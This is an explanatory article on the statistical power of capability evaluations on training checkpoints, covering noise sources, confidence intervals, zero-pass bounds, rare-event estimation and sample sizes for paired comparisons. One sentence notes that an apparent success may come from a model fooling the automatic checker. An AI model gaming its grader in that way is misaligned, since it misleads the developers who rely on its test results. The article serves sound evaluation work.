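# Statistical power of capability evaluations on individual training checkpoints

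## What does a score on a training checkpoint measure, and why is it noisy?

A large language model is a computer program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. A training run adjusts these parameters in many small steps, each computed from a new batch of data. The run usually has two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection of documents. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, and the training software strengthens whatever behaviour earned a reward. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) lists solving science problems and writing code among the skills that models learn in this second stage.

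During training, the software periodically saves a copy of all the model's parameters, called a checkpoint. In one experiment in *MaP*, a study of how to test models during pretraining, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2025) saved a checkpoint every 12.5 billion tokens (a token is a word or a fragment of a word). Each checkpoint is a complete model, so anyone with the file can load and use it while training continues.

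A capability evaluation tests what a model can do. Some evaluations consist of multiple-choice questions or math problems. Others are agentic, meaning the model works through many steps with tools such as a command line, and a program then checks the result. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used agentic evaluation, has 500 tasks that each require the model to fix a bug in real software, and automated tests check whether the fix works. The usual score is the pass rate, the share of attempts that succeed.

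Developers have practical reasons to run such tests before training ends. Thieves can steal a dangerous checkpoint, and insiders can misuse it, well before release, and a developer who learns of a dangerous skill early has time to tighten security. Some developers have also committed to act when a model reaches a specified level of capability, called a capability threshold. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes safety frameworks in which a developer names in advance the capabilities that would pose intolerable risk without sufficient safeguards, such as the ability to help people with basic technical training build and deploy chemical or biological weapons. Risk tiers in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI must likewise be measurable, based on capabilities and defined beforehand, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The law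 firm Gilbert + Tobin says the code also calls for lighter-touch evaluations at trigger points during development and training, ahead of the full assessment before release.

A more recent proposal would make measurement during development more important. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that developers should compare their models by pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text, and use it to inform shared safety standards. As Kaplan describes the plan, each developer would commit not to cross certain limits based on loss and other measurements until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour reached a milestone. Kaplan also points out that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning. A developer who wants to know what a checkpoint can do after reinforcement learning has to test its capabilities directly.

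Suppose a developer tests one checkpoint on n = 100 agentic questions, with K = 1 attempt per question. The checkpoint passes 20 of them, so its score is 20%. This test size is realistic. Wang (2025) observes in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* that leading agentic tests often have fewer than 1,000 questions and that one of them, Terminal-Bench, has fewer than 100.

### Where the noise comes from

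The 20% can be treated as an estimate of either of two quantities. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), as summarised in NIST's announcement *New Report*, distinguishes benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the particular questions in the test, while generalized accuracy is performance across the wider universe of similar questions. A developer worried about cyberattacks needs to estimate generalized accuracy, because the concern is the model's skill at attacking computers in general and the 100 exercises are only a sample of those that someone could have written.

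Question noise is the error from testing on only a sample of those possible questions. The checkpoint might have scored higher or lower on another 100 equally good questions. In an example from Wang, who calls this data noise, model A answers 50 of 100 true-or-false questions correctly and model B answers 52. Even if each model would give the same answers every time, this doesn't show that B is better, because the number of correct answers would typically vary by about 5 from one sample of questions to another. Question noise disappears only when the goal is to measure performance on those exact questions, as with a driving-theory test whose questions are public.

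Question noise is also easy to overlook during training. Developers often plot a model's score on one fixed test against the number of training steps and judge the noise by how much the curve wobbles. Wang shows that this wobble includes no question noise, because every point on the curve uses the same questions. An unusually easy set of questions raises the whole curve. This seriously distorts a comparison with a fixed capability threshold, but it affects a comparison between two checkpoints less, because much of the shift cancels.

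Answer noise arises because a model answers the same question differently on different attempts. Scores on a single agentic task can vary widely between runs. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents on office software, includes an expense-reimbursement task on which Qwen scored 0.80 in one run and 0.10 in another, while Gemini scored 0.10 twice and then 0.70. This variation only partly averages out over a whole test. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran several agents ten times each on the same 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. An agent's best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the agent and its settings.

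Lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks each token, did not eliminate this variation. At temperature 0, a model should always pick the most likely token and so produce the same output each time, but small differences in how the hardware rounds numbers and groups requests still occasionally change a token. Bjarnason and colleagues found that two runs often diverge within the first few percent of their tokens, after which the agent may follow quite a different plan.

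Checkpoint noise is short-lived variation in the model's true pass rate between neighbouring checkpoints. A checkpoint's true pass rate is the score it would get over all similar questions with unlimited attempts. Each training step responds to one batch of data, so the parameters fluctuate around their overall trend, and a checkpoint may be slightly better or worse than those saved just before and after it. *MaP* (Wang et al.) calls this parameter instability and treats it separately from measurement noise. The variation counts as error for a developer who wants to know how far the training run has progressed, but not for one who plans to use that exact checkpoint, because a lucky checkpoint really is more capable.

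### The variance of a score

Variance is the average squared distance of a quantity from its mean. It is convenient here because the variances of independent sources of error simply add up:

**variance of a score = (question variance)/n + (answer variance)/(nK) + τ²**

Question variance measures how much the chance of passing differs between questions. Answer variance measures how much the result differs between attempts at the same question, averaged over questions. Checkpoint noise has standard deviation τ. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) derives the question and answer terms, and the τ² term extends that formula to a model that is still in training.

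Adding questions reduces both question noise and answer noise, while adding attempts per question reduces only answer noise. Neither changes τ, and averaging it out requires testing more checkpoints. The formula also assumes that the questions are independent. When several questions share a text or a piece of software, the test contains less information than n suggests. Miller found that the correct standard error on one reading test was about three times the naive one.

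Two imaginary checkpoints illustrate the difference between question variance and answer variance. The first always passes the same 20 questions and always fails the other 80. Repeating the test would give 20% every time, so its answer variance is zero and its question variance is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. The second has a 20% chance of passing each question, so its question variance is zero and its answer variance is 0.16. With one attempt per question, both would produce a score like the developer's 20 out of 100, so that score can't be used to distinguish them. Making four attempts per question would halve the typical error for the second checkpoint but would not reduce it for the first.

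Real models lie in between. One agent that Bjarnason and colleagues tested solved 52.9% of tasks at least once in five attempts but only 15.5% in all five, leaving 37% with mixed results. The balance also varies between tests with the same pass rate. NIST reports two sets of questions on which a group of models averaged roughly 83%. On word problems about simple tables, the models were fairly consistent on each question, and their pass rates varied more from one question to another. On questions about logical validity, they were less consistent on each question, but their pass rates varied less across questions.

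A reasonable default is to attribute half of the total variance to the questions and half to the answers. This split follows from the beta distribution with parameters p and 1 − p, which Wang found fits the spread of pass rates across questions well for a model with pass rate p. For the checkpoint at 20%, each half is 0.08. The same split predicts that repeated runs on 500 fixed tasks will vary by about 1.3 points. Bjarnason and colleagues measured 1.0 and 1.8 points for two agents at temperature 0 with pass rates of 20.4% and 22.3%. Ten runs give only a rough estimate of this variation, so the default looks usable but not exact.

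The table applies the formula to the 20% checkpoint, with 0.08 for each variance. Each entry is a standard error, which is the typical size of the random error in an estimate and equals the square root of the estimate's variance. The last column adds a τ of 2 points as an illustration, since the real size of τ depends on the test and the training run.

| Questions (n) | Attempts at each (K) | Standard error without checkpoint noise | Standard error with τ = 2 points |
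|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 4.0 points | 4.5 points |
| 100 | 4 | 3.2 points | 3.7 points |
| 100 | unlimited | 2.8 points | 3.5 points |
| 400 | 1 | 2.0 points | 2.8 points |
| unlimited | 1 | 0 | 2.0 points |

A score is more precise when it comes from one attempt at each of 400 different questions than from four attempts at each of 100. But good agentic questions are slow to write, while another attempt at an existing question needs only computing time.

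### False alarms and power

A confidence interval turns the standard error into a range, using a method that covers the true value in a stated share of repetitions, usually 95%. The simplest method extends about two standard errors to each side of the score. For 20 passes out of 100, that gives roughly 12% to 28%, though better formulas exist for tests this small.

A false alarm is a signal that capability has risen, or crossed a threshold, when it has not. Suppose the developer knows from long testing that an earlier checkpoint had a true pass rate of exactly 20%. A later checkpoint attempts 100 fresh questions once each, and the developer will conclude that capability has risen if it passes 28 or more. Ignoring checkpoint noise, if the later checkpoint's true pass rate is still 20%, it has about a 3% chance of reaching 28 by luck and causing a false alarm.

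Now suppose the true pass rate has risen to 28%. The later checkpoint reaches the mark about 54% of the time, so the developer misses this 8-point rise nearly half the time. The probability that a test detects a real change of a given size is its power. The minimum detectable change, written δ, is the smallest true change that the test detects with a chosen power, usually 80%. Here δ is between 11 and 12 points. It would be larger if the earlier pass rate were itself an estimate from 100 questions, as it nearly always is.

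A developer who lowers the mark from 28 to 25 will catch more real rises but will also stop more often when there is no real rise. To gain power while keeping the false-alarm rate fixed, the developer has to reduce the standard error.

### Noise and bias

Averaging shrinks the random errors described so far, but it doesn't remove bias, which is error in the same direction every time. If something about the test consistently lowers a checkpoint's score, adding more questions and attempts gives a more precise estimate of a number that is too low.

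Changing the temperature alone can shift a score by much more than it varies between runs. In experiments by Bjarnason and colleagues, an agent passed 20.4% of tasks at temperature 0. With the same model and tools, it passed 31.4% of the same tasks at temperature 1.0, the setting the model's makers recommend. The ten runs at each temperature varied by only about 1 point, so a developer who tested only at temperature 0 would have had a repeatable result 11 points below what the model could do. Miller warns against lowering the temperature to reduce noise, partly for this reason, and gives a worked example in which doing so raises the score instead, from 67% to 75%.

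Scores on checkpoints from the middle of a run are especially prone to bias. A model fresh from pretraining continues text and has had little or no practice at following instructions. It may know how to solve a problem but ignore the requested format or keep writing after the answer, and an automatic checker will mark it wrong. Poor prompts and missing tools have the same effect. Wang and colleagues trained 12 small models in different ways, ranked them by their scores straight after pretraining, gave them all identical training in following instructions, and ranked them again. Half of all pairs of models changed order, as they would if the models were shuffled at random.

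Bias explains only part of that reversal. When the team counted a question as solved if any of 16 attempts succeeded, only 23% of pairs changed order, so relying on a single answer per question was also partly responsible. The models were also tiny by current standards. Still, the result is a strong reason to doubt a raw checkpoint's score until the checkpoint has had at least brief instruction training and a suitable prompt.

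This bias rarely stays constant between checkpoints, because models get better at following instructions as training proceeds, and the change distorts comparisons. A jump in score from 20% to 30% may come from a new skill, or from an old one that earlier scores did not reflect. In the second case, a model may have crossed a capability threshold that its developer is watching some checkpoints before the score showed it.

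Later training can also add capability that no test of an early checkpoint would detect. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, cites two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. Even an accurate score for a checkpoint taken before that stage would have been a poor forecast of the finished model.

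## How precisely does one test measure one checkpoint?

The checkpoint in the running example passed 20 of 100 questions, with one attempt at each. If the questions are independent, the standard error of such a score is

**standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n)**

where p is the observed pass rate. With p = 0.2 and n = 100, this gives 0.04, or 4 percentage points. The formula covers question noise and answer noise together, since with one attempt per question their variances always add up to p(1 − p). Checkpoint noise doesn't enter, because the developer wants the pass rate of this particular saved copy.

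The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or about two, on each side of the score, which here gives 12.2% to 27.8%. The 1.96 comes from the normal distribution, or bell curve. By the central limit theorem (CLT), the distribution of an average of independent results approaches this curve as the number of results grows. With few questions, or a pass rate close to 0% or 100%, the distribution of scores is lopsided and the bell curve fits it badly.

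### Intervals for small tests

The standard error depends on the true pass rate, but the normal interval uses 4 points for every possible rate. If the true rate were 12%, the standard error would be 3.2 points, and a score of 20% would be almost 2.5 standard errors above the true rate. If the true rate were 28%, the standard error would be 4.5 points, and the same score would be only 1.8 standard errors below it. So 28% fits the result better than 12% does, although the normal interval puts both at its edges.

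The Wilson interval corrects this by calculating the standard error separately for each candidate true rate. It includes every rate whose distance from the observed score is at most 1.96 times that rate's standard error. For 20 passes out of 100, the interval runs from 13.3% to 28.9%.

A Bayesian interval starts from a prior, which is the plausibility assigned to each possible true pass rate before the test. With a flat prior, all rates from 0% to 100% are equally plausible. After 20 passes and 80 failures, the result is a beta distribution with parameters 21 and 81, whose middle 95% also runs from about 13% to 29%. A developer who has tested earlier checkpoints could choose a narrower prior and get a narrower interval, but the interval would then depend on the assumption that capability changes slowly, which the test should check.

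At 100 questions, the three intervals differ by about a percentage point. On a test of 10 questions with 2 passes, the normal interval runs from −5% to 45%, while Wilson's runs from 6% to 51%. With no passes, Wilson's interval runs from 0% to 28%, but the normal interval has zero width at 0%, even though ten failures don't prove that the model can never succeed.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, measured how often such intervals contain the true pass rate. They drew 100 true rates at random between 0% and 100%, and for each one simulated 200 tests at each of four sizes: 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions. On 100-question tests, the 95% normal interval contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time, and it did worse on smaller tests. The bootstrap, which estimates error by repeatedly resampling the observed results, also fell short of 95%. The Wilson and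 beta intervals came close to 95% even on small tests. The Clopper–Pearson interval guarantees at least 95% but is wider than necessary.

Wang is less worried, and judges that at 100 questions the errors are significant only for large, improbable deviations. That seems fair for a mid-range score. If the true rate is 20%, the normal interval from 100 questions contains it 93% of the time. But the interval lies entirely below the true rate in 4.7% of tests and entirely above it in 2.0%, so it understates capability more often than it overstates it. The problem is larger at a true rate of 2%. About 13% of tests then produce no passes, the interval shrinks to the single point zero, and coverage falls to 87%. Developers watching for the first signs of a dangerous skill work in this range. Standard software computes the Wilson interval in one line, so there is little reason to use the normal one.

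### Several attempts at each question

When each question gets several attempts, the developer should first average the scores for each question. The standard error is then the standard deviation of those n averages, divided by √n. Miller warns against pooling all the answers as though each came from a different question. Suppose the checkpoint attempts each of the 100 questions four times and again scores 20%. Pooling the 400 answers gives a standard error of 2.0 points, but the correct figure is 3.2 with the default split between question and answer variance.

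Pooling results across tasks understates the standard error more as the number of attempts per task grows. In *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, Milletarì and Kundu (2026) simulated 20 attempts at each of 20 tasks, with success rates drawn at random between 0% and 100%. Pooling the 400 results gave a standard error of 2.5 percentage points, but the correct figure was 7.3. Answer noise alone would have produced a standard error of only 2.0 points, so unlimited further attempts at the same 20 tasks would still have left about 7.1 points of error.

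Pooling is legitimate only if the developer cares about those 20 tasks alone, because question noise then disappears.

### Related questions

Questions that share a passage of text or a piece of software raise the same problem, since a model that misreads the passage may get all of its questions wrong. Clustered standard errors allow for this:

**clustered variance = naive variance + (1/n²) × Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)**

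Here sᵢ is the score on question i, s̄ is the average score, and the sum runs over all ordered pairs of different questions in the same group. If scores within a group tend to fall on the same side of the average, the products are mostly positive and the variance grows. If they are unrelated, the products roughly cancel and the naive formula is about right. When a model always passes or fails a whole group, each group counts as one question.

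Miller computed both versions for Anthropic models on three tests. DROP and RACE-H ask several questions about each passage. MGSM has 250 school maths problems, each in ten languages. The last column of the table shows how many independent questions would give the same precision, calculated by dividing the number of questions by the square of the ratio.

| Test | Questions | Groups | Clustered ÷ naive standard error | Equivalent independent questions |
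|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 3.05 | about 1,030 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 1.88 | about 710 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 1.10 | about 2,890 |

RACE-H has fewer questions than DROP but measures more, because it has more passages and results within a passage are less alike.

Survey statisticians summarise the effect with the intraclass correlation ρ, which measures how alike results within a group are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). With m questions per group, the variance grows by a factor of about 1 + (m − 1)ρ. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested how well this kind of calculation predicts real errors. One test used GSM-Symbolic, which generates many versions of a school maths problem from a template. A small maths model's scores on 100 problems had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when the problems came from 100 different templates,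 and 9.2 points when they came from only 10. The ordinary 95% interval was no wider with 10 templates, and it contained the true score only about half the time.

Coding tasks from the same software project were much less alike than maths questions from the same template. Qiu found a ρ of about 0.04 for projects in SWE-bench Verified, compared with about 0.74 for the maths templates. If the developer's 100 questions were really 10 families of 10 variants, the standard error would rise from 4 points to 4.7 with the lower ρ and to 11 with the higher one.

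Clustered standard errors fail when a test has few groups, because the test then holds little information about how groups differ. Qiu tried a closely related method that resamples whole groups. Its 95% intervals contained the true score 85% of the time with 10 maths templates, 53% with two software projects and never with one project. Bowyer and colleagues likewise found that, on small simulated tests, clustered normal intervals didn't contain the true score as often as they should, while intervals from a Bayesian model that represented the groups explicitly did.

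A developer who tests many checkpoints can also estimate ρ from earlier results on the same test, then multiply the ordinary interval's width by √(1 + (m − 1)ρ) to account for the grouping. In Qiu's experiments with simple pass rates, this brought coverage on the concentrated tests back to between 93% and 98%. The estimate needs updating from time to time because ρ depends on the model as well as the test. Across 129 systems on SWE-bench Verified, ρ mostly ranged from 0.007 to 0.073.

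### When every attempt fails

Scores on many tests of dangerous capabilities start at zero and stay there for much of a training run. The usual standard error is then also zero, which wrongly suggests that there is no uncertainty. The developer can instead calculate how high the true pass rate could be without making a score of zero surprising.

If the true pass rate is p, one question fails with probability 1 − p, and n independent questions all fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%:

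**(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)**

If the true pass rate were above the bound, a test with no passes would happen less than 5% of the time. The bound is close to 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The table also gives the bound after a single pass, calculated the same way from the probability of at most one pass.

| Independent questions | Upper bound after no passes | Upper bound after one pass |
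|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 39.4% |
| 40 | 7.2% | 11.3% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 4.7% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.6% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.5% |

These bounds are one-sided, so the whole 5% risk of error is on the upper side. A two-sided 95% interval puts only 2.5% there, and its upper limit after 100 failures in 100 attempts is 3.6%.

A pass rate of a few percent can matter a lot to someone who can try many times. A model with a 1% chance of completing a task on each independent attempt has a 63% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts. At 3%, the chance is 95%. A hundred failures in testing therefore can't show that a patient attacker would fail, at least where failed attempts have little consequence and the attacker can recognise a success.

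The bounds apply only to independent trials, and repeated attempts at one task don't count as new tasks. Suppose a checkpoint fails all ten attempts at each of four tasks. The bound of 7.2% for 40 failures then holds for its average pass rate on those four tasks. For tasks of that kind in general, the sample size is only four, and the bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/4), or 53%. The bound is this high because even a checkpoint that always solves half of all such tasks and never solves the other half could produce this result. Four tasks drawn at random would all come from the half it never solves about 6% of the time, and it would then fail all 40 attempts.

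Even on a single task, a model that fails many times may still have some ability to succeed. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026), a study of how reinforcement learning changes reasoning, applies the 3/K rule to tasks that a model failed in all 128 attempts. The upper bound on the success rate is 2.3%, so the model could still succeed as often as once in 43 attempts.

Some developers split a long task into stages to learn more from failed runs. In the milestone method of Phuong and colleagues (2024), the evaluators start the agent at each stage several times, with the earlier stages already complete. On a four-stage task, two early Gemini models failed all ten runs at every stage, and the evaluators put the chance of completing the whole task in one try below 1 in 2,700. The bound is so low because the agent must pass all four stages, which means multiplying four small probabilities.

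Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, reanalysed those 40 failures for an agent that keeps trying. Counting each try at a single stage as one attempt, they calculated how many attempts the agent could make before its chance of finishing the task might exceed 1%. The limit is 185 attempts, at 97.5% confidence, if every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, but only 10 if the agent keeps the stages it has passed. Real tasks are often nearer the second case, since an attacker who has obtained a password doesn't lose it when the next step fails.

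Both figures also depend on conditions that the runs did not test. An agent must be no more likely to succeed from a state it reached itself than from one the evaluators prepared, there must be no way around the four stages, and the attempts must not share a hidden cause. The last condition can fail for ordinary reasons. For example, if a missing tool makes every run fail, 40 failures provide no more information than one.

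### Measuring very low pass rates

A developer who wants an estimate of the success rate, not just an upper bound, can keep sampling until the model succeeds. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023) call this PassUntil in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*. Their software samples answers to a question until r of them pass, then divides r by the number of attempts. They set r to 1 or 2 and stopped after about 100,000 attempts if too few answers had passed. They measured success rates of around 1 in 100,000 in small models that score zero on ordinary tests.

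Those tiny rates made it possible to see that performance on several tasks was improving steadily with model size, when it would otherwise have looked flat at zero. Using only models with up to 1.5 billion parameters, the team correctly predicted that a model with 2.4 billion would pass 5.99% of attempts at a set of coding problems. However, the largest model was very small by current standards, and some other tasks improved faster than the same formula allowed.

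PassUntil gives only a rough estimate of the success rate on any one question. If sampling stops at the first success, a 95% interval for the true rate runs from about one fortieth of the estimate to 3.7 times it. The estimate r/K, the number of successes divided by the number of samples, is also biased upwards, because a lucky early success produces a very high value. For a question with a true success rate of 1%, stopping at the first success gives an average estimate of 4.7%, and averaging over many such questions doesn't remove the bias. Waiting for a fixed number of successes r, where r is at least two, and using (r − 1)/(K − 1) removes the bias, as long as sampling never stops before the r-th success.

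The method also needs an automatic checker and questions whose answers a model can't guess. On a four-option multiple-choice test, random guessing succeeds 25% of the time, which hides any real skill far below that level. A hundred thousand attempts are affordable when a small model gives short answers, but not when each attempt is an agentic task that takes hours.

Statistical models can predict the results of many attempts from a smaller number. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, count the successes on each question and fit a beta distribution to the underlying success rates. They use this distribution to predict the share of questions that the language model would solve at least once in a much larger number of attempts. The prediction's accuracy depends on how well the distribution fits success rates near zero,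 where a small sample provides the least information.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolate across prompts instead. Anthropic researchers led the work, which asks how likely the most effective prompt among many thousands is to draw out a harmful answer. The method has three steps:

1. For each test prompt, measure the probability p that the model gives the harmful answer, and convert it to a score, −log(−log p).
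2. Take the ten prompts with the highest scores and fit a straight line between each score and the logarithm of the share of prompts that exceed it.
3. Extend the line to estimate the highest score among far more prompts.

Forecasts for 90,000 prompts based on 900 came within a factor of ten of the true value in 86% of misuse cases. That is accurate enough to distinguish a one-in-a-million risk from a one-in-a-thousand risk, but not to tell whether a checkpoint is just above or just below a capability threshold. The forecasts use a line fitted to ten prompts, so an unusual sample can make its slope badly wrong. The method also assumes that future prompts will resemble the test prompts, but real attackers adapt their prompts.

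Other techniques steer the sampling towards rare outcomes and then correct for it. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses importance sampling, which draws answers from a source that produces the rare outcome more often and gives each one less weight. For most harmful requests, estimates from 1,000 such samples agreed with estimates from 10,000 ordinary ones. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, sample from the original model but regularly shift the sampling to partial answers that seem likely to lead to the rare outcome. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) breaks a small probability into a chain of larger ones. For example, a one-in-a-million event might become six successive steps with a one-in-ten chance each, and each step takes a few hundred samples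 to measure.

All these methods need some signal that an attempt is getting closer to the target, and they can fail without warning. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026), which studies probabilities as low as one in a billion, reports that one form of importance sampling often found no input that triggered the rarest outputs and so estimated their probability as zero. The four studies estimate the chance of particular or harmful outputs. The chance of success on a long agentic task is harder to estimate, because an agent may seem close to success until it reaches a step it can't do.

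### Can a single success be enough?

Wang suggests that people accept agentic tests as small as Terminal-Bench, which has fewer than 100 tasks, because nobody can guess the solution to a very hard problem. A test of 100 true-or-false questions is noisy because a model can pass half of them by guessing. But no one would object to a sample size of one if a model solved an important open problem in mathematics.

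Wang accepts this but replies that the argument works only when the model succeeds. If a problem is so hard that one success would be decisive, the model will probably fail, and an expected failure provides no information. If success is fairly likely, one success isn't decisive, and the test has to meet the same statistical standards as any other.

Information theory measures, in bits, how much an observer learns on average from an attempt at a task. An attempt with an even chance of success yields 1 bit. An attempt with a 1% chance yields 0.08 bits, so it takes about 12 such attempts to learn as much. Suppose a model's true pass rate on ten very hard tasks rises from almost zero to 3% during training. With one attempt at each task, there is still about a 74% chance that all ten fail and the developer sees no change.

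How much a developer learns from one success depends on how the capability threshold is worded. One genuine success is enough to show that the model can do a task at all, but it is little evidence of how reliably the model can do it. If a model passes once in 100 independent attempts, the 90% interval for its success rate runs from 0.05% to 4.7%, and a developer might respond very differently to those two rates.

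The success also has to be genuine, but the model may have memorised the solution during training or fooled the automatic checker. Wang notes that job interviews and maths exams also rely on a few hard problems, but a human examiner looks at how the candidate reached the answer and whether it seems memorised. An automated test usually records only one bit, pass or fail, from hours of an agent's work. Wang thinks that as tests become smaller and harder, they will probably need to produce more information from each question.

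## How many questions are needed to detect a change between two checkpoints?

Suppose the developer gives a later checkpoint the same 100 questions, again with one attempt at each, and it passes 28, up from 20 for the earlier checkpoint. One way to judge the 8-point rise is to treat the scores as unrelated and add their variances. The scores have standard errors of 4.0 and 4.5 points, so the standard error of the difference is √(4.0² + 4.5²), or 6.0 points.

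Dividing a difference by its standard error gives its z-score, which is 1.3 for the rise from 20 to 28. Researchers usually call a difference statistically significant if its z-score is above 1.96 or below −1.96, because chance alone produces one that extreme only 5% of the time. The rise is not significant by this standard, but this calculation ignores that both checkpoints attempted the same questions.

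### Comparing results question by question

A paired comparison uses the change in result on each question. Suppose the later checkpoint passed 12 questions that the earlier one failed, and failed 4 that the earlier one passed. The other 84 questions had the same result both times, so they give no evidence about which checkpoint is better. If the checkpoints were equally capable, each of the 16 disagreements would be equally likely to go either way, and the typical gap between gains and losses would be √16, or 4 questions. The actual gap is 8 questions, so the 8-point rise now has a z-score of 2.0.

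The same rise could come from 22 gains and 14 losses. The standard error would then be √36, or 6 points, and pairing would not have helped. This happens when passing a question at one checkpoint does not predict passing it at the other.

Counting gains and losses in this way is McNemar's test, which *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card et al., 2020) calls the standard test for comparing two classifiers on paired data. With so few disagreements, exact coin-toss probabilities are safer than the bell-curve approximation. Sixteen fair tosses split 12 to 4 or more unevenly 7.7% of the time, but the approximation gives 4.6%. So even 12 gains and 4 losses isn't quite significant at the 5% level.

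The benefit of pairing depends on r, the correlation between the two checkpoints' results on individual questions. If both scores have the same variance, pairing multiplies the variance of the difference by 1 − r. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024) reports correlations between 0.3 and 0.7 for frontier models on popular tests. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) compared 40 pairs of models from a public leaderboard and found that an unpaired comparison would need a median of 2.15 times as many questions as a paired one.

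Checkpoints from the same training run are more alike than most pairs of models, but their scores across questions still aren't perfectly correlated. If half of the variance in scores comes from randomness in sampling the answers, even two copies of one checkpoint would have a correlation of only 0.5 with one attempt per question.

A developer planning a paired test should apply the reduction from pairing to the variance of the difference between the two scores, which includes noise from both checkpoints. Kotawala warns that developers can easily apply it to the variance of a single score instead, which halves the calculated number of questions. For example, a test needs 1,028 questions to distinguish pass rates of 65% and 60% with a correlation of 0.3, but this mistake gives 515.

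### The sample-size formula

Miller gives a formula for the number of questions a paired comparison needs. The formula treats checkpoints A and B as each having their own chance of passing a given question, written x_A and x_B.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| n | Number of independent questions |
| K_A, K_B | Attempts per question by each checkpoint |
| ω² | Variance across questions of the difference x_A − x_B |
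| σ_A², σ_B² | Answer variance of each checkpoint: how much results vary between attempts at the same question, averaged over questions |
| δ | Smallest true change that the developer wants to detect |
| α | Chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed, usually 5% |
| β | Chance of missing a true change of size δ, usually 20%, so that power is 80% |
| z_{α/2}, z_β | Distances on the bell curve that match α and β: 1.96 and 0.84 at the usual settings |

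The derivation has four steps.

1. Averaging K attempts divides the answer variance by K. The two checkpoints' random errors on a question are independent, so their answer variances add. The difference in scores therefore has a squared standard error (SE²) of (ω² + σ_A²/K_A + σ_B²/K_B)/n.
2. The developer chooses a cut-off for the measured difference. If nothing has changed, measured differences scatter around zero, and a cut-off of z_{α/2} × SE in either direction keeps the false-alarm rate at α.
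3. If the true change is δ, measured differences scatter around δ instead. For a share 1 − β of them to exceed the cut-off, it must lie z_β × SE below δ.
4. Setting the two expressions for the cut-off equal gives z_{α/2} × SE = δ − z_β × SE, so δ = (z_{α/2} + z_β) × SE.

Substituting the standard error from step 1 and solving for n gives

**n = (z_{α/2} + z_β)² (ω² + σ_A²/K_A + σ_B²/K_B)/δ²**

If the number of questions is fixed, the same equation gives the minimum detectable change:

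**δ = (z_{α/2} + z_β) √((ω² + σ_A²/K_A + σ_B²/K_B)/n)**

At the usual settings, z_{α/2} + z_β is 2.80 and its square is 7.85. The minimum detectable change δ is therefore 2.80 standard errors. A measured difference of 1.96 standard errors is enough to be significant, but a true change of that size would be significant only about half the time, because half of all measurements fall below the true value. Halving δ requires four times as many questions.

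A developer who cares only about rises can use a one-sided test, which puts the whole 5% risk of a false alarm on that side. This lowers the multiplier from 7.85 to 6.18 and reduces the number of questions by about a fifth. Raising the power of a two-sided test from 80% to 90% increases the multiplier from 7.85 to 10.5, or by about a third. Testing many checkpoints requires a stricter cut-off to limit the total number of false alarms, and therefore more questions.

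In Miller's first example, each question is scored between 0 and 1 with no answer noise, and ω² is 1/9. Detecting a 3-point difference requires 7.85 × (1/9)/0.03², or 969 questions, and Miller concludes that new tests should have at least 1,000. The second example has 198 pass-or-fail questions, the same ω², and an answer variance of 1/6 for each model. Increasing the attempts per question from 1 to 10 lowers the minimum detectable change from 13.2 to 7.5 points.

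Both examples use a slightly wrong value for ω², 1/9 instead of 1/12. Miller assumes that question scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and have a correlation of 0.5 between models, which gives 1/12. With the corrected value, detecting the 3-point difference takes 727 questions, and the extra attempts lower the smallest detectable change from 12.9 to 6.8 points. The advice to build tests of around 1,000 questions is still reasonable.

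### A rule for the variance

The formula requires values for ω² and the answer variances. Wang measured these by comparing all pairs of models on many tests, using millions of answers to individual questions. For MATH500, a set of 500 maths problems, Wang had about 1,000 answers per question from each model, enough to separate question noise from answer noise accurately. The main analysis included only pairs whose scores were within five standard errors of each other, since larger differences are not in doubt.

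The total noise in a paired comparison turned out to be highly predictable. With one attempt per question, the variance of the difference on a single question is roughly

**Var[A − B] ≈ p(1 − p)**

where p is the pass rate of the two models. This is also the variance of one model's result on one question, so the standard error of a paired difference is about the same as that of a single score.

The rule follows from the beta distribution used to set the default split between question and answer variance. Under that distribution, each model has an answer variance of p(1 − p)/2. If both models have the same chance as each other of passing each question, ω² is zero and the two answer variances sum to p(1 − p).

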